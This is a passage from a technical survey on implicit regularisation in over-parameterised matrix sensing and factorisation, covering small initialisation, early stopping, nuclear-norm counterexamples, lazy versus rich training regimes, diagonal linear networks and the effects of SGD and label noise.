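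The slow decline from α = 10⁻³ is simple to explain when the whole matrix is observed. A component that should be zero shrinks according to ds/dt = −2s², so from s = α² = 10⁻⁶ it takes until t = 500,000 to halve. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved that no choice of small α avoids this. If U has more columns than the rank of X*, the squared error eventually falls no faster than 1/T² in the number of steps T, whereas with exactly r columns it falls exponentially.

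A rectangular matrix needs two separate factors, L and R, and is estimated by LRᵀ. If a component that should vanish has size a in one factor and b in the other, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and the product ab eventually decays exponentially at the rate |a² − b²|. Both sizes start on the scale of α, so this rate is of order α². Xiong and colleagues proved exponential convergence for this case, at a rate that depends on the initialisation.

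With a small α, the error therefore reaches its floor in a number of steps that grows only as ln(1/α), but falling well below the floor takes time of order 1/α². If the floor is low enough for the purpose, this slow progress below it does no harm.

### Early stopping with noise

Real measurements contain errors, and a square U has enough freedom to fit them. *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) studied measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X*⟩ + eᵢ, where the eᵢ are independent random errors of variance σ². The noise adds the matrix (1/m) Σᵢ eᵢAᵢ to M. This matrix generally has full rank, and its largest component has strength of about σ√(d/m).

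Gradient descent fits the noise as if it were a set of additional weak components, each of which again appears after a delay of roughly ln(1/α) divided by its strength. If the weakest true component is 50 times stronger than the strongest noise component, the noise takes about 50 times as long to emerge. Reducing α lengthens the period between the two but does not prevent the noise from emerging. In a simulation with a square U, Ding and colleagues found that the training loss kept falling while the recovery error fell and then rose.

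They also proved how good the best moment is. Under RIP of rank 2r and from a small enough α, the squared error reaches at most a constant times

σ²κ²rd/m

after a number of steps that grows as ln(1/α). The bound contains the true rank r even when U has d columns. Since it takes about rd numbers to specify X*, no method could do much better, apart from the factor κ². The theorem requires an extremely small α, which Ding and colleagues regard as mainly an artefact of the proof. They used 10⁻⁶ in their experiments.

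The theorem does not provide a way to choose when to stop, because the best step depends on the unknown matrix. Ding and colleagues held back some of the measurements and stopped where the loss on these was lowest. The held-out loss estimates the squared recovery error plus the noise variance. The variance is the same at every step, so the held-out loss and the recovery error are lowest at about the same step. Ding and colleagues proved that the recovery error at the chosen step is nearly the best possible, and that the number of held-out measurements needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps compared. The method also worked for restoring an image by fitting a deep network to it, with some of the pixels held back.

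Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with rectangular factors and a fully observed noisy matrix. Their 250-by-200 target had rank 5 and overall size 1, so its components had a typical strength of about 0.45, while the strongest noise component was about 0.002. With a small initialisation, the test error fell close to the statistical optimum of about 0.0045 before the model fitted the noise, but the model eventually overfitted unless training was stopped early. With a moderate initialisation, the test error never got close to the optimum, so even early stopping could not match the result from a small initialisation.

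Jiang and colleagues' theorem on the gap between successive singular values (the counterpart of eigenvalues for rectangular matrices) does not assume that a true low-rank matrix exists. It therefore also covers targets whose smaller components are real but weak. For these targets, the stopping time determines how many components the solution keeps. The guaranteed period for rank r is a fraction of the run proportional to the relative gap, so the stopping time has to be precise when successive singular values are close. They left the extension to partial measurements for later work.

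Noise does not always make early stopping necessary. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, studied noisy rectangular sensing with a penalty that keeps the two factors balanced. For a d₁-by-d₂ target, they proved that at every step t the largest singular value of the error is at most a constant times the larger of

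1/(ηt + 1/λ_r) and κσ√((d₁ + d₂)/m),

where λ_r is now the smallest non-zero singular value of X*. The optimisation error keeps shrinking until only the noise term remains, and further training does not raise the bound.

This is compatible with the overfitting that Ding and colleagues observed, because Chen and colleagues start near X* and require at least on the order of k²(d₁ + d₂) measurements, where k is the number of columns. For a square problem with k = d, that is more than the number of entries in the matrix, so their guarantee applies when the model has only a moderate number of surplus columns. Their bound on the total squared error grows with k, whereas the bound for a well-timed stop grows with the rank r. Going by these bounds, training a 10-column model of a rank-5 matrix to convergence gives roughly twice the squared error of a well-timed stop.

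### Whether newer algorithms remove the need for a small α

Much of the recent work aims to remove the slow tail and the dependence on tiny initial weights. One approach is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient for U by the inverse of UᵀU. In a direction where U has size u, this divides the gradient by u². The growth equation ds/dt = 2s(λ − s) then becomes

ds/dt = 2(λ − s),

so a component no longer has to be large to grow quickly. Small components catch up quickly, but all components now approach their targets at the same relative rate. Incremental learning disappears, just as it does when gradient descent adjusts the entries of X directly.

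A stronger RIP assumption can ensure recovery of X* without small initialisation. In *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) update the two factors in turn and prove geometric convergence to near-optimal error from a random start of any scale. They assume RIP at rank k + r, while the small-initialisation theorems assume it only at a small multiple of r. At rank k + r, the uniqueness argument covers every matrix that k columns can represent. Without noise, X* is then the only perfect fit, so the algorithm doesn't need a bias towards it.

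Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing*, split U into an orthonormal matrix of directions and a smaller matrix of magnitudes, and train the two separately. They prove exact recovery at a geometric rate from a random start that need not be small, and the rate improves as k grows. They too assume RIP at a rank above k.

| Result | Initial weights | RIP must hold at rank | Steps covered |
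|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | small | 4r | an interval |
| Stöger and Soltanolkotabi | small | 2r + 1 | one step |
| Ding and colleagues | small | 2r | one step, located with held-out data |
| Liu and colleagues | random, any scale | k + r | all, down to the noise level |
| Wei and colleagues | random, not small | k + r + 1 | all |

The difference matters most when k is large. Liu and colleagues need a number of measurements proportional to d(k + r). At k = d, this is on the order of d², the number of entries in the matrix. Wei and colleagues require such a small δ that their sample size is at least d⁴ for every k, ignoring constants, although a symmetric matrix has only about d²/2 distinct entries. With d⁴ measurements, solving linear equations would be enough to determine X*. Their proof explains faster optimisation, but it does not show that weight normalisation selects a low-rank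 solution when more than one matrix fits the measurements.

Preconditioned methods can also keep the preference for low rank by adding a small damping term to UᵀU before inverting it. Components below the damping level then grow in proportion to their size, so the strongest still come first. Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang introduced a damped method in 2021. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that this method reaches the statistical error bound under noise without the slowdown of plain gradient descent, but it needs a good starting point. Another damped method, ScaledGD(λ), starts from very small weights, and Liu and colleagues note that it needs RIP only at rank r + 1.

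Initial weights also don't need to be small if their direction is chosen well. *On the Crucial Role of Initialization for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from U₀ = X*Ω, where Ω is a random matrix of any scale. The columns of U₀ then lie in the column space of X* and stay there under preconditioned gradient descent, so there is no error part to suppress. The number of correct digits eventually doubles with each step, but adding a tiny amount of noise to U₀ reduces this to ordinary geometric convergence. The method needs X* to be fully observed, whereas in matrix sensing its column space is unknown.

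Adding random noise to the weights during training is a standard way to escape saddle points, but it can undo the benefit of small initialisation. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, tested this on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3. The perturbed method recovered the matrix when the factor had three columns. With four, it converged to a solution of higher rank with a large error, because the noise also made the weights grow in directions where they should have stayed near zero.

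They proved that far smaller perturbations are enough, because the time to escape a saddle point grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the perturbation size. In their experiments γ = 10⁻¹⁵ worked, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The guarantee still requires starting close to the set of matrices of rank at most r. Weights near zero always meet that condition, even when r is unknown.

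## Which solutions small initialisation selects and where the matrix results fail

The RIP theorems don't establish whether small initialisation biases the solution towards low rank or towards small nuclear norm. With enough measurements that satisfy the RIP, a low-rank X* is both the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data and the one with the smallest nuclear norm, so recovering X* is consistent with either bias. With fewer measurements, or when each measurement is a single entry, the lowest-rank matrix and the one with the smallest nuclear norm can differ.

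### The nuclear norm conjecture

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. For UUᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues, this equals the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of the squared entries of U, so the fit with the least nuclear norm has the smallest weights. Statisticians often minimise the nuclear norm as a substitute for rank, because rank is hard to minimise.

In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start minimises the nuclear norm without any penalty in the loss. Their conjecture covers any full-rank starting matrix, multiplied by α and trained to convergence. If the end points approach a limit that fits the data as α goes to zero, that limit should have the smallest nuclear norm of all fits without negative eigenvalues. A similar result was already known for linear regression, where gradient descent from zero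 reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute (A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair) and an initialisation proportional to the identity. Symmetric matrices that commute share their eigenvectors, so the components interact only through the measurement errors. In a two-dimensional example, UUᵀ is diagonal with entries x₁ and x₂, and the single measurement is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. Two of the possible fits have rank one: (1, 0), with nuclear norm 1, and (0, 2), with nuclear norm 2. Because x₁ has twice the weight of x₂ in the measurement, its percentage growth rate is always twice that of x₂. If training starts from U = αI, then x₂ = α√x₁ throughout. Training ends near (0.61, 0.78) from α = 1 and near (0.995, 0.010) from α = 0.01, so shrinking α leads to the fit with nuclear norm 1.

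The proof doesn't depend on how the measurement errors change over time, so it also covers updates that use only some of the measurements at each step, as SGD does, provided the steps are infinitesimally small. It fails when the matrices do not commute, because the result then depends on the order of the updates.

Gunasekar and colleagues tested the general case experimentally on a grid of three-by-three symmetric matrix completion problems, with 15 patterns of four observed entries and 10,000 combinations of values for each pattern. With small initialisation, most solutions had close to the minimum nuclear norm, and numerical error could explain the largest deviations. On MovieLens, a set of about 100,000 film ratings, gradient descent reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, against a minimum of 8,391, but its test error was 0.263, lower than the minimum-norm solution's 0.288.

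### When least norm and lowest rank disagree

In the earlier matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, b), the entry b is hidden. If the model has the form UUᵀ, b = 4 gives both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm. A model with two separate factors, LRᵀ, can also represent values of b below 4. Rank one still requires b = 4, where the singular values are 5 and 0, but the nuclear norm is smallest at b = 1, where they are 3 and 1 and sum to 4. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore fills in the hidden entry with 1 instead of the 4 that minimises rank.

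Replacing each 2 with 100 makes the disagreement much larger. The rank-one solution has b = 10,000 and nuclear norm 10,001, while b = 1 gives a nuclear norm of 200. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, rewrote this problem with a symmetric four-by-four matrix, which doubles both norms. They proved that gradient flow converges to the rank-one solution as the initialisation scale goes to zero. This refuted the conjecture using a matrix one size larger than those in the grid search.

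This follows from incremental learning. One component can fit all three observed entries, so training ends before a second component has grown, no matter how large the hidden entry has become.

Experiments had already cast doubt on the conjecture. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* also compared factorisation with direct minimisation of the nuclear norm on 100-by-100 matrix completion problems. The solutions differed only when few entries were visible. In those cases, factorisation from small weights gave solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values are substantial. This pattern was stronger in deeper factorisations.

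The same paper extended the commuting-case theorem to products of any depth, still with the ordinary nuclear norm. It also gave an example that ruled out deeper products minimising a measure closer to rank, such as the sum of the singular values raised to some power p below 1. In the example, training from a multiple of the identity ends at a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0. The matrix still fits the data if ε is added to two of its off-diagonal entries. This changes the non-zero singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε, so their sum stays the same but the sum of their p-th powers falls. At ε = 1 the rank drops to one, so training does not find the lowest-rank solution in this example.

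### A case where every norm grows without limit

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) constructs a problem that rules out all norms. A two-by-two matrix has 1s off the diagonal, 0 in the bottom-right corner and a hidden top-left entry x. Every exact fit has determinant −1 and therefore rank two. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, but as x grows, the smaller singular value shrinks towards zero and the matrix approaches rank one.

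Under gradient flow from balanced factors, a singular value that starts above zero never reaches zero, because its rate of change shrinks at least in proportion to its size. So if the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive. As training brings the off-diagonal entries towards 1 and the corner entry towards 0, the determinant can stay positive only if x is larger than about 1 divided by the corner entry. Therefore x grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, and so does every norm of the matrix. If the true value of x is 0, the training error goes to zero while the test error goes to infinity.

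The determinant is positive with probability one half under the usual random initialisations. Multiplying the weights by α does not change its sign, so a smaller scale does not avoid the problem. The theorem holds for two or more factors, but it does not guarantee that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved convergence to zero loss only for two factors and an initialisation proportional to the identity. In their experiments with other initialisations and depths, x also grew as the loss fell, and the effect was much stronger with three factors than with two.

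The conjecture applies only when a limit exists, so this example does not strictly contradict it. Changing the observed 0 to 0.01 removes that objection. A positive determinant then forces x to be at least 100 at zero loss, so the nuclear norm is above 100, even though a fit with nuclear norm 2 exists. This is Li, Luo and Lyu's problem with the entries rearranged and divided by 100. Razin and Cohen's argument covers half of all random initialisations at any scale and depth, while Li, Luo and Lyu's covers almost all initialisations, but only for two factors and as the scale goes to zero.

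### Greedy search by rank

Li, Luo and Lyu proposed that gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialisation follows the same path as an algorithm they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. The algorithm starts at the zero matrix, adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent with the rank limited to one. Until it reaches a minimum of the loss, it keeps adding a tiny component, raising the rank limit by one, and training all the components again.

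Their proof is complete for the first round if one direction at the start is strictly steeper than the rest. If that round converges to a matrix that fits the data, gradient flow ends at the same matrix as α goes to zero. For later rounds, they also assumed that each round ends at a local minimum among matrices of its rank, and that gradient flow arrives there with some weight already in the next direction. For three or more factors, they proved the match only for starts proportional to the identity and only for the early part of training.

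They also compared gradient descent with the greedy algorithm numerically, on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed. As they reduced the initialisation scale, gradient descent's path moved closer to the greedy algorithm's.

A greedy search may not find the lowest possible rank, because the best rank-one approximation can be a poor starting point for the best rank-two one. Describing training from small initialisation as a greedy search is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it minimises rank. The greedy description also applies to the limit as the initialisation scale α approaches zero. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) found that ordinary factorisation from a finite α gives only approximately low-rank solutions, whose singular values fall off faster when training starts closer to zero.

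The nuclear norm conjecture still stands for commuting measurements and wherever the least-norm and lowest-rank solutions coincide. No general theorem about rank has replaced it. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) still presents the low-rank bias of deep linear networks at small α as an expectation based on the simpler problem of recovering a vector.

### What the data and the target must supply

A preference for low rank helps only if the target has low rank and the data are sufficient to identify it. In one simulation, Gunasekar and colleagues took 25 measurements of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2, which has about 100 degrees of freedom. Gradient descent from small weights still found solutions of low nuclear norm, but no method could have recovered the matrix from so few measurements.

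The positions of the observed entries matter as well as their number. Suppose the data consist of the two diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix, both equal to 1, and the model is UUᵀ. The gradient for each row of U then involves only that row:

du₁/dt = (1 − ‖u₁‖²)u₁,

and likewise for u₂. Each row changes in length until it reaches 1 but never changes direction. The hidden off-diagonal entry therefore ends as the cosine of the angle between the two initial rows. From αI it is 0 and the solution has rank two. From a random start it can be anything between −1 and 1. The scale α has no effect, even though two rank-one solutions exist.

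Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, studied this effect for products of two separate factors. They call the observed entries connected if any one can be reached from any other by moving between observed entries in the same row or column. If the entries are disconnected, training splits into separate problems that share no weights, so nothing aligns their solutions.

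They illustrated this with three-by-three matrices. The first has observed entries 1 and 2 in the top row, 3 below the 1, and 5 in the bottom-right corner. The second adds a 4 to complete the top-left block, and the third adds a 6 in the bottom-left corner, which connects the block to the 5. Training from small random weights gave these results:

| Observed entries | Lowest rank? | Least nuclear norm? |
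|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 5: disconnected, block incomplete | no | no |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5: disconnected, block complete | no | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6: connected | yes | no |

The same rule held for every possible pattern of observed entries in a three-by-three matrix. Training found the lowest rank if and only if the pattern was connected. The two-by-two counterexamples to the conjecture also fit this rule, since their three observed entries are connected.

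In another test, Bai and colleagues tried to recover 100 random ten-by-ten matrices of rank one from 19 entries each, the minimum number needed. Errors were small for two connected patterns of observed entries and much larger for a disconnected one, partly because disconnected entries don't determine the matrix. In a rank-one matrix, each entry is a row factor times a column factor, and disconnected entries don't fix the relative size of the factors in separate blocks. Many rank-one matrices then fit the observed entries, and no method can identify the true one. But factorisation from small weights doesn't find any of these rank-one matrices.

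Gradient descent also stops being equivalent to greedy search when the data are disconnected. Bai and colleagues tested both methods on a three-by-three matrix with observed entries of 1, 3, 3 and 9 at the corners and 5 at the centre. Both fitted the corners first and then the centre, ending at rank two. The greedy algorithm filled the hidden entries with zeros, while gradient descent filled them with values that depended on the random seed and did not settle as the initialisation scale shrank. The first stage ends at a point where the loss can still fall without an increase in rank, which violates one of Li, Luo and Lyu's assumptions.

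For connected data, the initialisation scale affects the rank of the solution. Bai and colleagues tested this on a four-by-four matrix with one missing entry, which has rank three only if that entry is 1.2. They tried initial weights with variances from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁶. Large initial weights almost always led to rank four, and the fourth singular value kept shrinking as the variance decreased.

Their theorems cover less than the experiments suggest. They proved that when the data form separate, complete blocks, the limit has the least nuclear norm, provided that it exists and fits the data. To prove that the limit has the lowest rank, they had to assume that training reaches the best solution at every rank along the way, and they did not prove that connected data ensure this.

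Adding a third factor changes the result, because all the entries share its weights. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) reports simulations on 20-by-20 matrices with only the diagonal observed, the most disconnected pattern possible. Even products of three factors showed a strong bias towards low rank. If the factors started as multiples of the identity, a deep product would stay diagonal and keep full rank on the same data, so the direction of the starting weights matters here as well as their size.

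### Drawing weights at random until they fit

According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the data generalise, so gradient descent would not need to favour simple solutions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* tests this in matrix factorisation by replacing training with Guess & Check, which draws all the weights at random, checks the training loss, and repeats until the loss falls below a chosen threshold.

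The first theorem concerns the width k, which is the number of columns in the first factor and rows in the second (and the size of any factors in between). As k grows with the threshold fixed, the chance that a draw that fits the data generalises approaches the chance that a single random draw made without using the data does. For normally distributed weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k. The theorem covers linear networks and those with an anti-symmetric non-linear function such as tanh.

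Each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent normal random variables. The measured part of the matrix is then independent of the unmeasured part, so selecting draws that fit the measured part gives no information about the rest.

Gradient descent can generalise in the same wide, two-factor model. The study cites a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues that guarantees this under RIP, but only for very small initial weights. The variance of these weights must shrink at least as fast as k^(−27/2) as the width k grows, so doubling the width divides the permitted variance by more than 10,000.

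The second theorem concerns depth. It assumes linear layers, a rank-one target and measurements that satisfy RIP. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution and rescaled so that the product of all the layers has size one. Among draws that fit the measurements, the chance of failing to generalise is at most of order 1/d, where d is now the number of layers. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others, so the product is close to rank one even without fitting any data. RIP ensures that if such a matrix fits the measurements, it is close to the target.

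The experiments used five-by-five target matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. With two factors, Guess & Check got worse as the width increased, until it did no better than a single random draw. With the width fixed at five, it improved as the depth increased to ten factors, approaching the performance of gradient descent. Gradient descent from small weights generalised well at every width and depth with linear and tanh units. It generalised less well across widths with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

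In the wide two-factor model, then, low rank comes from gradient descent starting at small weights rather than from the architecture. Starting at large weights does not give the same benefit. In the very deep model, the architecture alone can produce low rank. The amount of data may also matter. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling in networks with binary weights generally shrinks as the training set grows.

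The two theorems are not directly comparable, because only the depth theorem rescales the weights. The width theorem fixes the threshold before letting the width grow, so at any given width, random draws that meet a strict enough threshold might still generalise. The depth theorem covers only rank-one targets, and a bias towards rank one would be wrong for a target of higher rank.

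## From matrices to networks: initialisation scale, feature learning and SGD noise

For networks beyond matrix factorisation, theorists understand the lazy regime best, because linear models are easy to analyse.

### Why a large scale keeps the weights near their start

Let f(w) be a network's outputs on the training data as a function of its weights w, and let w₀ be the initial weights. The linearised network is

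f̄(w) = f(w₀) + Df(w₀)(w − w₀),

where Df(w₀) holds the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. The linearised network can still be non-linear in its input, but it is linear in its weights. The derivatives act as fixed features of the input, and training only chooses how to combine them. Theorists call the inner product of two inputs' features the tangent kernel.

Every network stays close to its linearisation for the first few steps, but in lazy training it stays close until the end. Chizat and colleagues showed that a large output multiplier c produces this behaviour in almost any model whose initial output is zero. If the output is cf(w), the weights need to move only about 1/c as far to change the output by a given amount. Over such a short distance the derivatives hardly change, so the linear approximation stays accurate. They divided the loss by c² to keep the speed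 of training comparable, and proved that after any fixed training time the distance the weights have moved and the difference between the outputs of the network and its linearisation are both of order 1/c.

The smallest example has two weights and the output c(u² − v²), with u = v = 1 at the start and a target of 1. Gradient flow keeps the product uv constant. With c = 1, u ends at 1.27, so the derivative of u² − v² with respect to u, which is 2u, rises by 27%. With c = 100, u ends at 1.0025 and the derivative rises by 0.25%. Starting from u = v = 10 with no multiplier also raises the derivative by 0.25%.

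The initial output has to be zero, or at least small, because a large multiplier magnifies it too, and the weights would then have to move a long way to cancel it. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a sufficient condition for laziness,

‖cf(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / (c‖Df(w₀)‖²) ≪ 1,

where y is the vector of targets and D²f holds the second derivatives. The first factor is the distance the outputs have to travel, and the rest measures how much the derivatives change along the way. Experimenters usually meet the condition by subtracting the initial output or by pairing each unit with a copy of opposite sign, as v does for u in the example.

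Chizat and colleagues also trained wide image networks with c = 10⁷ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A linearised VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 61.7% test accuracy, against 89.7% for the ordinary version. But the linearised network reached only 61.0% accuracy on its training data, so most of this gap comes from failing to fit the data. The small ReLU networks described earlier are better evidence, because they fitted the training data even when they started from large weights.

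### How width enters

Widening a network can also make it lazy. Take a two-layer network that adds up the outputs of k hidden units and multiplies the sum by c. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for random starting weights whose average output is zero, the left-hand side of their condition is at most of order

1/√k + 1/(ck).

With c = 1/√k, both terms vanish as the network gets wider. If every unit shifts its output in the same direction, the k shifts add up, so each only has to be about 1/√k to change the network's output by one. With c = 1/k, each unit's shift has to be of order one whatever the width, so the features still change in wide networks. In a test with 100-dimensional inputs and a three-unit target network, the test loss rose with width for c = 1/√k but stayed fairly close to zero for c = 1/k.

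The usual default, γ = 0.5, corresponds to c = 1/√k, because the second layer has k inputs and its weights have standard deviation k^(−1/2). Very wide networks with default weights are therefore lazy. Chizat and colleagues stress that this does not describe the networks that perform well in practice, which are far from the infinite-width limit.

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding rule for matrix factorisation. The model is UVᵀ, where both factors have k columns and random entries of standard deviation α. The entries of the product start at a size of about α²√k, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Each row of U and V has a squared length of about α²k, because squared terms cannot cancel, and these lengths determine how fast the product can change. A wide factorisation can therefore start with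 a tiny output and still train in the lazy regime.

For commuting measurements, they proved that in the limit of infinite width, with an initial product that shrinks to zero, the solution depends on the starting weights only through α²k. They also tested matrix completion, which the theorem doesn't cover, on rank-one 10 × 10 matrices with 60 observed entries. The behaviour changed at around α²k = 1, with gradient descent reaching nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm well below that value and leaving the unobserved entries at their initial values well above it. If both factors have standard deviation k^(−γ), then α²k = k^(1−2γ), so any γ above 0.5 moves this model towards the rich regime as the width k grows.

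### A model solved at every scale

Lazy training is one extreme, and the incremental learning of the matrix theorems is close to the other. Woodworth and colleagues solved a model that covers everything between them. It predicts y from d inputs as β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with each coefficient written as

β_i = u_i² − v_i²,

and every u_i and v_i starts at α. Theorists call this a diagonal linear network. When all coefficients are positive it behaves much like the diagonal matrix example given earlier, and the v_i allow negative coefficients and make the initial output zero.

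Suppose g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i. In suitable units of time, gradient flow gives

du_i/dt = −g_i u_i and dv_i/dt = g_i v_i.

Whenever u_i grows by some percentage, v_i shrinks at the same percentage rate, so u_i v_i stays at α². If z_i is the logarithm of u_i/v_i, it follows that

β_i = 2α² sinh(z_i), where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2.

Each g_i is the sum over training examples of the prediction error times the i-th input. The vector z is therefore a combination of the training inputs, with one unknown weight per example. Requiring a perfect fit determines these weights.

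Take a single training equation, β₁ + 0.8β₂ = 1. Here z₁ = ν and z₂ = 0.8ν for some number ν, and solving for ν gives:

| α | β₁ | β₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.610 | 0.488 | 1.098 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.486 | 1.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.885 | 0.144 | 1.029 |
| 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.025 | 1.005 |
| limit of zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For large α, z must be small, so sinh(z) is close to z. The coefficients are then proportional to the inputs, 1 and 0.8, which gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, or ℓ2 norm. For small α, z must be large, and sinh(z) grows exponentially, so a modest difference in z becomes a large difference in β. As α approaches zero, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 norm, which here uses only one input.

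Woodworth and colleagues proved that at every α between these limits, if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the fit with the smallest value of

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(β_i/α²), where q(s) = 2 − √(4 + s²) + s·arcsinh(s/2).

For small s, q(s) is about s²/4, which gives the ℓ2 norm. For large s, it is about |s| ln|s|, and because the logarithm varies slowly, the penalty is nearly proportional to the ℓ1 norm.

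The solution becomes sparse slowly as α falls. In the example, β₂ is about α^0.4 once α is small, so dividing β₂ by ten requires dividing α by about 300. If the second input were 0.95 instead of 0.8, β₂ would be roughly α^0.1, and the same reduction would require dividing α by 10¹⁰. At α = 0.0001 the solution would still be about (0.72, 0.29). Woodworth and colleagues proved in general that a moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest ℓ2 norm, while their guarantee for the ℓ1 norm requires an α exponentially small in d. They suggest that this is why the small-scale limit has been hard to reach in experiments on matrix factorisation.

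How much this matters depends on the amount of data. If the inputs are random and only r of the d true coefficients are non-zero, the ℓ1 solution generalises from about r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. In simulations, α had to be extremely small when the number of examples was close to the minimum for the ℓ1 solution, but with slightly more examples a much larger α was enough. As with low rank, the preference has to suit the target. If the true coefficients in the example were 0.61 and 0.49, the largest α would give the best answer.

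Replacing the squares by D-th powers gives a deeper network. The small-scale limit is still the ℓ1 solution for any D ≥ 2, but for D ≥ 3, α only needs to be polynomially small, consistent with the advantage of a third factor in matrix problems. An explicit penalty on the squared weights would instead favour a small sum of |β_i|^(2/D), which encourages sparsity more strongly in deeper networks.

### SGD noise as a smaller starting scale

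The formula for β_i depends on u_i v_i staying at α². That holds for infinitely small steps but not for steps of finite size η. One step multiplies u_i by 1 − ηg_i and v_i by 1 + ηg_i, so it multiplies their product by

1 − η²g_i².

A step with ηg_i = 0.1 reduces the product u_i v_i by 1%, whatever the sign of g_i. Successive gradients of opposite sign can cancel in their effect on β, but the reductions in u_i v_i accumulate. The trained model therefore behaves as if it had started from a smaller α.

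Full-batch gradient descent with finite steps has this effect too, but SGD has more of it, because the gradient from a single example is usually larger than the average over all examples. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed a continuous-time model of SGD. They proved that, with high probability and for small enough η, it reaches the fit that minimises the same penalty Q but with α replaced by

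α_i = α exp(−2ηa_i ∫L dt),

where a_i is the average square of the i-th input and the integral adds up the training loss L over the whole run. The noise comes from the prediction errors, so it fades as the loss approaches zero. A run in which the loss falls slowly therefore ends with a smaller effective scale and a sparser solution.

They tested the formula on a problem with 100 inputs, 40 examples and five non-zero coefficients. After running SGD from α = 0.01, they computed the effective scale from the recorded losses and started full-batch gradient descent at that scale. Gradient descent converged to nearly the same solution as SGD. They also proved, under somewhat stronger conditions, that the ratio of effective to actual scale falls as a power of α, so SGD helps most when the initial weights are already small.

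Noise from small batches helps much less when α is large. Pesme and colleagues observed that the integral of the loss goes to zero as α grows, and they expect SGD and gradient descent to reach the same solution. Very small steps also remove most of the benefit, because η is a factor in the exponent. This fits the poor result of SGD in the earlier matrix-sensing simulation.

### Label noise and large steps

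Batch noise stops once the model fits every training example, but adding random errors to the labels at each step sustains it. In the formula of Pesme and colleagues, this label noise adds a term to the loss inside the integral, which further shrinks the effective initialisation scale. Too much label noise slows training or prevents convergence.

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Shape Matters* that label noise can fully compensate for a bad initialisation. Their model has coefficients v_i², all starting from the same value, which can be very large. Exactly r of the true coefficients are one and the rest are zero, and the number of examples is at least of order r², ignoring logarithmic factors. With strong enough label noise and a learning rate lowered in three stages, SGD recovers the true weights to any chosen accuracy with probability at least 0.9. Larger starting weights require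 stronger noise.

This works because label noise changes each weight in proportion to its current size. A weight multiplied by 1.1 and then by 0.9 ends up 1% smaller, so repeated noise drives unneeded weights towards zero, where they receive almost no further noise. Gaussian noise of the same strength in every direction does not have this effect. HaoChen and colleagues proved that with at most d/3 examples, gradient descent with Gaussian noise has no stable distribution to settle into, even if all the true coefficients are zero. In their simulation, the weights diverged.

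A deep network, VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-100, showed a similar contrast. Training in large batches gave worse results than training in small ones. Adding label noise to the large-batch updates improved results by around 15%, which closed the gap, while the best-tuned Gaussian noise improved them by only about 2%. The experiment supports the claim that the form of the noise matters, but it doesn't establish that the noise worked by reducing an effective initialisation scale.

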